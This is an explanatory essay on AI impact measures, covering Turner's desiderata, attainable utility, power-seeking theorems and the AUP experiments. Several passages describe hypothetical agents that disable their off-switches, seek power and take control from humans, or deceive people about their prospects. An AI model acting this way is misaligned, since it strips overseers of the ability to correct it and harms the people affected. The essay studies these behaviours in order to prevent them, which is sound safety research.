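# Impact as a natural kind: whether there is one simple, principled concept of impact

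## What the 2018 "natural kind" requirement asks of an impact measure

In AI safety research, an impact measure is a rule that scores how much an agent's action affects the world. A designer would subtract the score from the agent's reward, so that the agent avoids large effects unless the reward they bring exceeds the penalty. Stuart Armstrong posted the first suggestions for such a rule in the early 2010s, and very little published work followed for about five years, according to Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019). Interest then picked up, and in 2018 Alex Turner published "Impact Measure Desiderata", a list of sixteen properties that a safe impact measure should have.

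One of the sixteen requirements, headed "natural kind", is that the measure rest on a concept that is universal and crisply defined. People easily confuse whether such a concept of impact exists with whether a simple and safe formula would follow from it. Even if the concept exists, a designer can have a clear idea of what to limit and still write down a formula that a clever agent gets around.

### Why penalise impact at all

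The case for an impact penalty starts from the expectation that designers will get the goal wrong. Yudkowsky's *Low impact*, an undated page from the online reference work Arbital, illustrates this with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron while changing as little else as possible. If told to paint every car pink, it would not release nanomachines that keep replicating after the last car is painted. The approach is attractive because designers don't have to list the possible harms in advance. If the penalty covers all large effects, it covers the large bad ones too, including those that nobody thought of.

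Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise the worry about wrong goals in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that maximises a fixed stand-in for what its designer wants, one that rewards only outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent tends towards catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They also show that constraining capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still produces something of value. This is a good reason to constrain the agent somehow, but it doesn't show that an impact penalty would work, because the result is about limiting what the agent can do, and a penalty only changes what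 it chooses to do.

### The formal setting

Researchers usually state impact measures inside a Markov decision process, a stripped-down model of choice. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward, which is a number attached to each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the notation of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on has the return

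r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …

A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions given what has happened so far. The optimal value of a state is the highest expected return that any policy can obtain from that state.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1, once, for reaching the far side of a room, and γ is 0.9. The straight path takes two steps and breaks a vase, while the detour around it takes four. The straight path is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the optimal value is 0.9 and the robot breaks the vase. Suppose we now use an impact measure that scores the breakage at 1, and subtract λ times that score from the reward on the first step. If λ is 0.2, the straight path is worth only 0.7, so the robot takes the detour. If λ is 0.1, the straight path is worth 0.8, and the robot still breaks the vase.

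All the difficulty is in defining the score. An impact measure is supposed to cover the things nobody thought to write down, so a programmer who writes "broken vase = 1" by hand has only corrected the goal for one case.

### The list, and the entry on natural kinds

According to Turner, no approach in 2018 met his standards. Some of the sixteen requirements concern the size of the penalty, which should grow with the scale and irreversibility of an effect. A larger group concerns bad incentives. For instance, the agent should not resist correction or leave a mess if somebody switches it off halfway through a task. It should not undo its own results to make the world look untouched, which Turner calls "offsetting", a term whose meaning was later disputed. It also should not stop other people from changing things, or get them to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. Other requirements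 are practical. The measure should work with any task and need only a reasonable amount of computation, and designers should know how much impact it permits before they switch the agent on.

In his two-sentence entry on "natural kind", Turner writes that the measure should make sense ("there should be a click") and that its motivating concept should be "universal and crisply defined". He gives no example or reason, though he gives both for four neighbouring requirements. Most of what one can say about what "natural kind" means comes from those four.

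An agent can compute a "value-agnostic" measure without knowing human goals. Turner's example is the share of initially reachable states that the agent can still reach, which he contrasts with a neural network that takes two states as input and outputs how much "bad change" has occurred. The opposite is "value-laden". A category is value-laden when it "passes through human goals and desires", so that an agent could not apply it reliably without a lot of complicated information about what people want. The definition Turner quotes matches the opening of Arbital's *Value-laden* word for word. Yudkowsky probably wrote that page, since Arbital's index credits him with the companion page on low impact and the two pages make the same argument.

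The page's example is a cure for cancer. If the cure raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, that probably matters little, but if it raises serotonin by 5% and changes the patient's emotional state, that matters a lot. The chemistry alone doesn't determine which change is important, so "important side effect" is a value-laden concept, as is "bad side effect". Plain "side effect", which covers everything people care about and much else, might have a simpler boundary, just as a library of every possible book contains less information than a library with only one particular book.

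Turner's requirement expresses this hope, and on the Arbital pages it is only a hope. The library analogy also shows that simplicity isn't enough, because a category that includes everything is simple but useless. *Low impact* describes this failure in a measure that defines impact as the number of variables an action influences. Every action, even switching a transistor, has some tiny influence on everything in its future light cone (all the places its effects could ever reach). All actions therefore get the same maximum score, and the agent behaves as if it had no penalty.

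Turner has two reasons for keeping values out. Impact measures are insurance against a failure to teach an AI human values, so a measure that relied on learned values would fail in the same circumstances. And a robust measure of *bad* impact would already solve the larger problem, since one could tell the agent to maximise its negative. Marklund and colleagues' second paper, by contrast, distinguishes a broken vase from a catastrophe by how far an agent's performance falls below the value of a world without the agent, and it measures value by the designer's true preferences. That is a sensible way to analyse disasters, but it would not help as a penalty inside an agent that has those preferences wrong.

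A representation-agnostic measure gives the same score however the agent describes the world. A penalty on the movement of atoms would clearly violate this because, as *Low impact* points out, it might return zero as soon as the AI concluded that there are no atoms, only quarks. An environment-agnostic measure works in any computable environment, not just the small grid it was tuned for. Turner imagines a definition of impact on which humans and aliens would agree, or even intelligent patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He offers this as an intuition ("one imagines") and doesn't argue for it, but it is the clearest statement in the entry on natural kinds of what "universal" means.

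Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggested the remaining one of the four, "apparently rational". The design should look reasonable and need no hacks. Hard-coding into the agent the belief that it shouldn't stop people from pressing its off-switch would break this requirement. Turner writes that if we put ourselves in the agent's position, we should be able to tell a plausible story about why we act as we do, without referring to some special part of our model that we may inexplicably never update. His reason is that a reasonable design is more likely to fail gracefully. That may be true, but it is a rule of thumb about engineering and doesn't show that the concept is right.

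### What philosophers mean by the term

In philosophy the phrase has a stricter use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural if the grouping reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. Zinc meets this standard, but culinary vegetables don't, although the category is far from arbitrary. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, stresses that members of a real kind have more in common than the property that picked them out, so the category supports predictions, whereas round green things share only roundness and greenness. Turner uses the phrase more loosely and seems to want a concept that isn't gerrymandered. Impact comes in amounts, which makes it a candidate quantity, like mass, rather than a kind, like zinc. On the encyclopedia's criteria, things with a mass of 1 kg don't form a kind either. A "click" is also a reaction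 in the person who hears the definition.

A relational concept can be a natural kind. This matters because Turner later argued that impact is a change in an agent's ability to get what it wants, which is a relation between an event and an agent. The traditional examples of natural kinds are defined by inner structure, such as the 79 protons in a gold atom, but Tahko's *Natural Kind Essentialism* collects cases that don't fit this pattern. An acid, defined as a proton donor, needs something to donate to. A disease may be defined by its cause, and a species by its ancestry.

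A relation to somebody's *goals* is more awkward, since the original idea was independence from human interests. The Arbital page treats "poison" as value-laden (people disagree about vodka), but humans and aliens could share a definition of "poisonous to x" and still need to know a good deal about x to apply it. A concept of impact might work the same way. It could be universal and crisply defined, as a natural kind should be, while an agent would still have to know human goals to tell how large an impact on humans was. "Natural kind" and "value-agnostic" are therefore separate requirements. Philosophy won't settle whether such a concept counts as a natural kind. Slater's *Less Work for Theories of Natural Kinds* describes a field that has splintered since the 1970s, and discusses Ian Hacking's view that there is no such thing as a natural kind.

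### A penalty of two

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, tested the list with a deliberately silly measure in the comments under Turner's post. Suppose the agent's utility is at most 1 and doing nothing always yields 0. The measure penalises every other policy by 2. Any policy that involves acting now nets at most 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than 0, so the agent provably never acts.

Shah said that this penalty satisfies every requirement on the list except "natural kind", but it meets some of them only on a generous reading. To get the smooth trade-off between task and impact that Turner wanted, Shah would add one's favourite impact measure to the 2. He counted the requirements about scale and irreversibility as met because an agent that never acts never does anything large or irreversible. One could also object that a flat penalty of 2 for doing anything looks very much like a hack,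 and so fails "apparently rational" as well.

Even with those quibbles, the example is awkward for the list. The penalty doesn't use human values, and it works under any description of any environment that has a "do nothing" option. It is also arguably universal and crisply defined, in the ordinary sense of those words. But it has no connection with impact. "Everything except doing nothing" is as miscellaneous a group as Khalidi's round green things, and the penalty is the same for making tea as for boiling the oceans. Only the click is left to rule the measure out.

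Turner replied, correctly, that the penalty fails the list by Shah's own account. But earlier in the same exchange he had sorted his requirements into those one can see from the design, those one can prove, and two that are "indeed subjective", one of which was "natural kind". His own grading in the follow-up post, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), was subjective too. He writes there that his earlier work had seemed like strong evidence against any simple core to impact, but that he now believes there is one. He gives his new measure a tick for "natural kind" because its core idea "fully explains my original intuitions", where a tick means anything from probably true to provably true. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner's measure, which is evidence that the measure is useful but doesn't settle whether other people should agree that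 it captures a natural kind.

### Turner withdraws the list

In August 2019, in a comment under Barnett's post, Turner wrote that he no longer thought the list should be "our guiding star", though he found Shah's shorter set of three (objectivity, safety and usefulness) about right. He thought that people who argued over a requirement were really arguing over whether it would lead to good things, and that each probably had a different purpose in mind for impact measures. He proposed looking directly at the process of getting an AI to do what we want, which usually means specifying a goal, watching the result and correcting it. An agent can wreck that process by making what we want infeasible or harder to get, or by gaining or keeping so much power that we can no longer correct it. Turner called both catastrophes, and suggested that researchers look for designs that naturally rule them out.

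Turner completed his withdrawal of the checklist in a note dated 31 July 2020 at the top of the original post. He wrote that he no longer endorses "this way of grading impact measures" and referred readers to *Reframing Impact*, his later series of posts. He still believed that impact has a simple core.

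## The view that impact is a change in an agent's ability to get what it wants

In *Reframing Impact*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), put aside the question of what penalty to build and asked: "Why do some things seem like really big deals to us?" People asked directly which things are impactful are tempted to answer an easier question, how much two states of the world differ. Turner thinks he made that mistake in early 2018. The question of why we *feel* that something is a big deal must have an answer, because something in our heads produces the feeling. In the opening post, he asks readers who already have another conception of impact to consider whether his makes sense as "a thing-to-call-'impact'", rather than check it against their own.

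### From pebbles to a definition

The size of an impact depends on the goals of the agent it affects. On the imaginary planet Pebblia, robots called Pebblehoarders place moral value on collections of pebbles. If all the pebbles turned into obsidian blocks, which the robots consider worthless, this would be about as bad for them as the shattering of Earth would be for us. A human who heard the news would have lost nothing, and would mostly worry about relations with the Pebblehoarders. Even small differences in goals matter, since a Pebblehoarder that values only its own collection has no reason to mind what happens to other collections.

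Next, we learn that somebody is torturing humans on Iniron, a planet far from Earth. We care a great deal despite the distance. XYZ doesn't care, and even if it were on Iniron, it would only wonder how the torture affected its own concerns.

How much an event matters to an agent can depend on where the agent is. Turner gives the example of an asteroid hitting Earth. If you and XYZ are both on Earth, it is a disaster for both of you, since XYZ can't hoard pebbles if it is dead. If you are both on Pebblia, you would still feel the loss, but XYZ would not mind at all.

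*Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019) also uses the examples of a traffic jam, which matters to late commuters and hardly to anyone else, and the sun going supernova. If we had grown up expecting the sun to explode, learning that it won't would be momentous. But we have always expected it not to, so the same fact has zero impact on us. By the same reasoning, a supernova that everybody had long expected would have no impact on the day itself, because the impact came earlier, when people found out.

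Turner then gives readers fifteen minutes to find one sentence of everyday language that covers all these cases. The sentence has to mention what the agent wants, because goals matter. It has to mention what the agent can still bring about, because that is what position changes. And it has to describe a change, because an expected fact has no impact. His answer is that when we judge how big a deal something is, we ask "How does this change my ability to get what I want?" Attainable utility is his name for how well an agent can expect to achieve a given goal from where it stands, so for an agent with a particular goal

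impact of an event = attainable utility after learning of it − attainable utility before

Several readers came close to this view. One proposed measuring impact as a percentage change from what the agent had expected, but the reply was that percentages give odd results. In an invented example, a fall from 1,000 to 10 is a 99% loss and a fall from 10 to 0 is a 100% loss, but an agent should surely devote more resources to preventing the first.

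### Value impact and objective impact

Turner splits impact into two components. Value impact matters only to agents with particular goals, and objective impact matters to agents in a given position almost regardless of their goals. Suppose a Pebblehoarder, a gardener and a painter live in the same town, and we score each one's attainable utility from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented, and each event happens separately.

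| Agent | Before | After the pebbles turn to obsidian | After an asteroid hits the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebblehoarder | 80 | 5 | 2 |
| Gardener | 70 | 70 | 3 |
| Painter | 60 | 60 | 1 |

The obsidian takes 75 points from the Pebblehoarder and none from the others, so its impact is a value impact. The asteroid ruins all three, so its impact is objective. Numbers in different rows shouldn't be compared, because nothing determines how many points of painting a point of gardening is worth. Many events have both components. A promotion is a value impact to the extent that you care about the new position, and an objective impact to the extent that the extra cash is useful for lots of things.

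Even "objective" impact depends on where an agent is. Finding $100 matters to almost any agent standing there, but not to everyone in the universe. One reader objected that cash would be useless on Pebblia if the locals traded only in pebbles, and Turner agreed that the importance of resources depends heavily on context. He also sets aside agents that value all outcomes equally, since even an asteroid strike doesn't change their prospects. He calls such goals contrived and expects them to be rare under any reasonable way of counting goals.

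Objective impact is the part of the theory closest to what Turner wanted in 2018, a concept on which humans and aliens would agree. He finds its existence surprising because alignment researchers are used to the idea that no argument persuades every possible agent. When a reader asked for a general way to tell objective impact from the theory's other component, Turner declined to draw an exact line. He expected any natural event to affect either a very low or a very high percentage of agents, with exceptions only for artificial cases, such as a machine that shuts off every agent whose encoded goal starts with a 0.

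Another reader gave a more ordinary exception, getting into a PhD programme at Berkeley. This had felt impactful mainly because it offered a chance to learn about AI alignment and to be near friends. The reader didn't value being a student for its own sake, and those benefits would not help just any agent. A simpler case is a non-transferable $100 gift voucher for GameStop, a chain of video game shops, which helps with a fair number of goals and is useless for many others. Such cases are probably common, and a driving licence and a knowledge of Portuguese are two more. The definition of impact still applies to them, but they suggest that value impact and objective impact are two ends of a scale.

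### Attainable and expected utility

The expected utility of a course of action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In "The Gears of Impact", the post that closes the first part of the series, Turner describes attainable utility as roughly the best of the possibilities one considers. Suppose you have a free Saturday and could go hiking (worth 8 to you), buy groceries (5) or relax at home (3). Your attainable utility is 8, while your expected utility if you chose at random would be about 5.3. If the supermarket closes, making a trip there worth 0, the average falls to about 3.7, but your attainable utility is still 8 and the closure hardly bothers you. If the road to the trail closes instead, your attainable utility drops to 5, and the closure does bother you.

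As one reader pointed out, what an agent could get and what it expects to get are the same if it is sure to pick the best plan, but people are not sure to do that. Someone who could go hiking but knows they will stay on the sofa loses little when the road closes. Turner allows for this, since he takes felt impact to depend on people's beliefs about the world and about their own future actions. The formal version of attainable utility is the optimal value of a state in a Markov decision process, which assumes the best possible policy and so idealises felt impact.

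The reliance on beliefs also explains the Iniron example, in which the torture was going on before we heard of it and only our beliefs changed. But it causes trouble when a machine is supposed to protect our attainable utility. In a comment on a later post, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave the example of people who care about the happiness of ghosts. If the machine protects what they *believe* they can achieve, it has a reason to deceive them. If it protects what they can really achieve, nobody knows what that means when the goal is to make ghosts happy. Turner accepted the point and added a worse case, in which the machine distracts a driver who is about to realise that the car is heading for a cliff, because realising this would lower the driver's estimate of their prospects. He conceded that the formalism isn't good enough to use as an explicit objective.

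### The argument against world-state accounts

Earlier writers on impact measures mostly assumed that impact is primarily a change in the state of the world. TurnTrout (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, considers two versions of this view, one based on the positions of particles and the other, which he had proposed in 2018, based on the identities of objects. In three minutes, he thought of several cases that the object version gets wrong, including losing your keys, flunking a critical test in college and losing your sight.

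His more general argument concerns ontology, the stock of things we think the world is made of. A world-state account has to describe the world in some ontology. To test whether our feelings of impact depend on that ontology, Turner imagines someone who has no idea what anything is made of, but can still go about their day, and who receives a $20,000 bonus. He predicts that the bonus would feel exactly as good as if they knew about atoms. This counts against comparing particles, but it's weaker than it looks against comparing everyday things, because a person ignorant of physics still has a picture of the world with money in it, and the bonus changes that picture.

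In an ontological crisis, a person's basic picture of the world changes, as when somebody studies physics and concludes that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner had such a crisis around 2017 and vividly remembers being unsure what was a big deal until it ended. If these feelings didn't depend on a person's ontology, the crisis should have left them unchanged. Attainable utility explains why they changed, because a person who doesn't know whether anything has value can't tell whether their prospects have changed. Kaj Sotala, who has written on how people's concepts serve their values, replied that most ontological crises don't change the core values, which he suspects are feelings such as being loved or safe. If Sotala is right, the only case Turner offers is an unusual one.

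In the simplest example, somebody jumbles stars that we can never reach, which changes the state of the world enormously but doesn't matter to us. In Sotala's version, a pile of money moves from the moon to Alpha Centauri and your shopping plans stay the same. Ricardo Meneghin, another commenter, objected that only an infinitely powerful computer would register the jumbled stars as a huge change. A useful agent's own picture of the world emphasizes what matters and leaves out the rest, so one could compare states within that picture. But the agent's goals determine what matters in the picture, so anyone who argues this way concedes most of Turner's view.

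He doesn't deny that something physical has to differ for an event to feel impactful, just as a calculator's output depends on the state of the world although the calculation is about numbers. His last argument is that preserving a vase is important because of what it means to somebody, but there is no further reason why it's important that people can get what they want.

The vase example also raises the question of *whose* ability counts. On the podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan said that a broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer put it on the table, not because the robot has lost an ability. Turner's method of penalising agents still measures the robot's abilities. He agreed that this is largely because a human's possible actions are so hard to specify.

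### What the equivalence theorem does to the contrast

One of Turner's own results seems to count against all this. In an appendix to his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that in a finite, deterministic Markov decision process, one can reconstruct the structure of the environment from the attainable utilities. Conversely, anyone who knows the environment can compute how well each goal could be achieved from each state, so the environment's structure and the attainable utilities contain the same information.

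A house with three rooms shows how the proof works. From the hall you must go to the kitchen or the cellar, from the kitchen you must go back to the hall, and once in the cellar you stay there. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward for the present room counts in full. If the goal is to be in the cellar, with a reward of 1 for each step spent there, the attainable utility is 10 in the cellar, 9 in the hall and 8.1 in the kitchen. These numbers alone show that the cellar leads back to itself, that the hall is one step away from it and that the kitchen is two. For the goal of being in the kitchen, the numbers are about 5.3 in the kitchen, 4.7 in the hall and 0 in the cellar, so there is no way out of the cellar. Adding the goal of being in the hall completes the map, and in general one goal per state is enough to do this.

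The theorem only holds if you know which goal produced which values. With a discount factor of 0.5, a value of 1.5 could be a reward of 1 followed by a move to a state worth 1, or a reward of 0.8 followed by a move to a state worth 1.4. The theorem also fails when actions have random results. For example, a lift might have buttons for floors 2 and 3, and a third button that picks one of those floors at random. Whatever your goal, the random button never beats the better of the other two, so attainable utilities are the same with or without it. This exception fits Turner's view fairly well, since the random button makes no difference to an optimal agent.

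Within the limits, though, the theorem awkwardly implies that every change of state has an impact on *some* goal. The goal of being in one particular state has its highest attainable utility in that state, and at most γ times that utility anywhere else (10 in the cellar, 9 in the hall). In a finite deterministic model, jumbling the stars is therefore a disaster for an agent that wanted the old arrangement, and it doesn't matter to us only because we have no such goal.

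When all goals are taken together, then, world state and attainable utility differ in emphasis, as Turner himself says. The difference becomes substantial when one considers particular goals. A single goal assigns one number to each state, and many states can share a number, so differences that don't matter to that goal drop out. A measure based on world state also needs some rule for which differences count, and Turner's theory explains where our own rule comes from. But using the theory to measure impact requires knowing the goals. A commenter, riceissa, pointed out that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to tell whether an action has a high impact in this sense. Turner answered that the theory is descriptive, explaining why people find things impactful, and that he had not yet discussed what to implement.

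### Is it a tautology?

One reader thought it was a tautology to claim that nothing is a big deal unless it affects whether you get what you want. Turner agreed, but thought the claim worth stating because almost all earlier writing on impact had failed to acknowledge that we want an AI to leave us able to get what we want. As an example, he cited a post on relative reachability, a measure based on which states an agent can still reach. The post defines a side effect as an unnecessary "disruption of the agent's environment", such as breaking a vase. Turner would say instead that breaking the vase is a side effect because we would have trouble mending it.

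That is a fair defence of a definition, but a tautology can't also be a discovery about human psychology, and some of Turner's readers reported feelings that don't fit it. One described a taxi driver who doesn't care where he drives. When a customer names an address, everything the driver is about to do changes, but his prospects stay exactly as good as before. The reader called this impact, and would have accepted a definition based on *how* we can get what we want instead of *how well* we can get it. Turner replied that when he imagines being the driver, it feels like learning something, not like being impacted. He said that how much plans change is a valid thing to study but wasn't his subject.

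Another reader imagined learning that something long ago vaporised an alien planet whose joys and sufferings cancel exactly under your morality. The reader said this feels like a big deal, even though it changes neither your prospects nor your best action. Turner said that it didn't feel that way to him at all. He added that people who go by their own understanding of which emotion he means will probably find edge cases, and that he can't easily correct them without access to their emotions. This may well be true, but it means that no reader's report could count against the theory.

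The definition also depends on what "want" means. Turner cites a University of Michigan study in which researchers could knock out the brain circuits for "wanting" and "liking" separately in rats. Rats without the "liking" circuits ate as much as before but showed no satisfaction, and rats without the "wanting" circuits enjoyed food but seldom sought it out. Turner imagined losing each system himself and thought both would be bad in different ways, but he had not considered at length which sense of "want" the definition needs.

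Filan asked why Turner had started from intuitions about impact instead of collecting situations in which an AI might do harm and looking for what they have in common. Turner said it was mostly a matter of exposition, and that he would have taken another approach if the intuitions had been "garbage and misleading". His evidence for the intuitions is introspection and the reactions of about 20 people he showed the first part of the series to before publishing it. He later gave a 95% probability to the claim that the theory describes how people feel impacted, although he had allowed in an early post that some of his conclusions might hold only for people like him. He noted that people can differ in ways nobody would have guessed, since some have no mental imagery.

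## From the concept to a formula: power and attainable utility preservation

An event that matters to nearly every agent in a given position must change their ability to achieve goals in general, which Turner calls power. Money is a form of power because it helps with most goals, and someone who is tied up has very little power. Basing an impact measure on power rather than on one agent's goal is attractive because a machine can average over many possible goals without knowing which of them people have.

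### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state s in a Markov decision process as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the optimal value of the state and R(s) is the reward for being in it now. The average is over a probability distribution of reward functions, each representing a possible goal. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front converts the discounted total into a reward per step, since the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

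Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of k end states, where it stays for good. Each end state has an independent reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The agent picks the best one and collects its reward, M, at every step after the current one, for a discounted total of γM/(1 − γ). The factor in front cancels everything except M, so power is the average of the largest of k random draws, which is k/(k + 1). The agent's power is 1/2 with one end state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

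If a landslide then closes the way to two of the three end states, power falls from 3/4 to 1/2. But the remaining end state is the best one under a third of the possible goals, so an agent with one of those goals loses nothing. Agents with other goals lose 3/8 on average. Power can therefore fall without an objective impact in Turner's sense, which has to affect agents with nearly any goal.

Power also depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution rewards only being dead, death is the most powerful state. Turner and his co-authors deal with this by considering any distribution together with all the variants made by swapping which states receive which rewards. If the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, at least as many variants give the first state more power as give it less. They also prove that, under certain symmetries, the optimal behaviour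 for most goals is to keep options open. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, because a dead player can reach only one final screen.

The paper acknowledges that counting variants does not estimate their probabilities, because designers are more likely to write down some goals than others. The theorems also cover only optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments. Thorstad raises five challenges to results of this type in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

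### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner calls an event a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. In *Reframing Impact* he proposes the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that an agent pursuing an unaligned goal as well as possible will tend to cause a catastrophe, because such goals usually give it reasons to seek power. A goal is unaligned, roughly, if the best way of pursuing it isn't what we want. For example, a machine that maximises paperclips would have a reason to take the resources people are using, even without any hostility towards them, because it could make more paperclips with those resources.

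Turner allows for exceptions. An agent that achieves its goal best by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless. An agent that values our suffering for its own sake would be catastrophic for a different reason, and an AI that mismanages an electrical grid might set off a nuclear war without seeking power.

The conjecture follows from two sub-claims. The first is that people can still get much of what they want in the long run as long as they keep control over the future. This isn't true of every conceivable agent. For example, an agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe can't get anything it values once someone ties one. Turner thinks human goals are less fragile, because we value many things in many places and can usually build something good again with time, energy and resources. The second sub-claim is that, realistically, an agent has a reason to take control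 from us only if doing so gives it more power to achieve its own goal.

If both are true, a designer can protect human goals without describing them. The agent would ruin our prospects only by taking control, and would take control only to gain power. It can estimate its own power without knowing what we want, so the designer can reward it for its task and penalise it for changing its power. Turner imagines a paperclip agent of this kind making production somewhat more efficient, but not building lots of factories or copying itself. Stopping dangerous AI systems also takes power, so the penalty would prevent anyone from using an agent with good goals to do it.

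The weakest part of this argument is the link between the AI's gain and our loss. Turner and his co-authors wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking agents disempower others. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of somebody who invents the computer and sells it, which gives both the inventor and the buyers more power. Turner described a preliminary result from work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs add up to a constant. The players' total power is at least that constant, and equals it only if everyone is already playing as well as possible against the others. For example, two bad chess players both have the power to win, because each could play well enough to beat the other's actual strategy. Turner had no formal result for games in which everyone can gain, but he expects that people already compete so hard for power that the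 straightforward ways for an AI to get more would mostly involve taking it from them.

### The penalty, term by term

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) turns the idea into a formula. The designer chooses N auxiliary goals, and for taking action a in state s the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × (1/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

R(s, a) is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a and then does whatever is best for that goal. Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the attainable utility if the agent first does nothing for one step. The formula averages the absolute differences between these two values over all N goals, and λ sets the weight of that average. Doing nothing is the baseline here, but other baselines are possible.

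Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, whose attainable utilities are 10, 6 and 8 if it does nothing and 4, 7 and 8 if it pushes a crate into a corner. The absolute differences are 6, 1 and 0, so the penalty, which is their average, is about 2.3. The robot's average attainable utility falls by only about 1.7, because the gain on one goal partly offsets the loss on another. Gains and losses never cancel in the penalty, so it is always at least as large as the change in power over the auxiliary goals, and often larger.

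A penalty on losses alone would not deter the agent from disabling its off-switch. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve any goal, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain in its ability to achieve goals. This is why the penalty covers gains too, even though nobody minds a helper becoming more useful.

### Five small grids

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tested AUP on five levels, each a small grid. The agent had at most 20 steps, and at each step it could move in one of four directions or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for completing its task, which was usually to reach a goal square. The experimenters subtracted 2 from its score for a side effect, but the agent never observed this deduction. By default it had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between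 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about which side effects to avoid. This paper's version of the penalty divides the total change by the total attainable utility of doing nothing (7/24 for the robot with the crate), so the penalty does not depend on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

The comparison was with an ordinary learning agent and with relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

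| Level | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Wedging a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the conveyor belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

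In Correction, the agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so it passes by letting people switch it off before it finishes the task. A simpler version of AUP that looked only one step ahead failed this level. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step and disabling it then, which are almost equally good for most goals. The full version had a perfect model of the level and compared the results of acting and then waiting with the results of waiting throughout.

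The table probably overstates AUP's advantage over relative reachability. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels too if it used AUP's baseline and also penalised gains, and a version of AUP that penalised only losses failed Correction. The results therefore support those two design choices more than the choice to measure attainable utility instead of reachability. It was more surprising that five random auxiliary goals were enough. If attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, one would expect to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

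### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to a much larger setting, SafeLife. This game is based on Conway's Game of Life and has billions of states, and disturbances in it can spread chaotically. The agent earned its reward by building grey patterns in marked places or removing red cells. The experimenters measured how much it disturbed green patterns, which did not affect the reward.

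This time the agent had only one auxiliary goal. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then usually spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal and 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty.

Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, AUP had about 28% of the side effects when building patterns in the easiest levels and about 75% when removing red cells. It had 63% in levels with more green cells, where it also earned less reward. In levels where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, it had 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward. These figures depend considerably on which levels the game happens to generate. In a second batch of runs on the easiest task, AUP with the same settings had just over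 half of the side effects.

The experiment also included a penalty on world state, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its initial value. With this penalty, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP when removing red cells and in the levels with more green cells, but it earned less reward. Where yellow cells kept appearing, it usually earned no reward. The baseline may explain much of this failure, because a comparison with the initial state penalizes the agent for yellow cells it did nothing to create. AUP used a different baseline, so the result does not clearly support Turner's view that world state is the wrong thing to measure.

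Turner and colleagues suspect that preserving attainable utility for one random goal protects green patterns because attainable utilities are strongly correlated across goals. Destroying patterns removes options useful for many goals, so it probably reduces attainable utility for whichever goal one picks. Turner said on AXRP that he had no formal explanation when he wrote the gridworld paper, and that he began the work on power to find one.

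The correlation can't be the whole explanation. In SafeLife, four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, whereas in the gridworlds more goals had helped. The single goal was also less arbitrary than "random" suggests, since the network had learned regularities in what the agent saw. When the experimenters used a random projection of the screen instead, side effects fell by 48% in the levels with yellow cells but only slightly elsewhere. On the podcast, Turner advised giving auxiliary goals the same format as the task's reward, which might be about objects, for example, but not about the position of every molecule. A designer who follows this advice doesn't have to specify human goals, but does have to choose what kind of thing the goals are about. Measuring the agent's own abilities may also miss damage that it causes far away.

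### Penalising the agent for getting better at its own task

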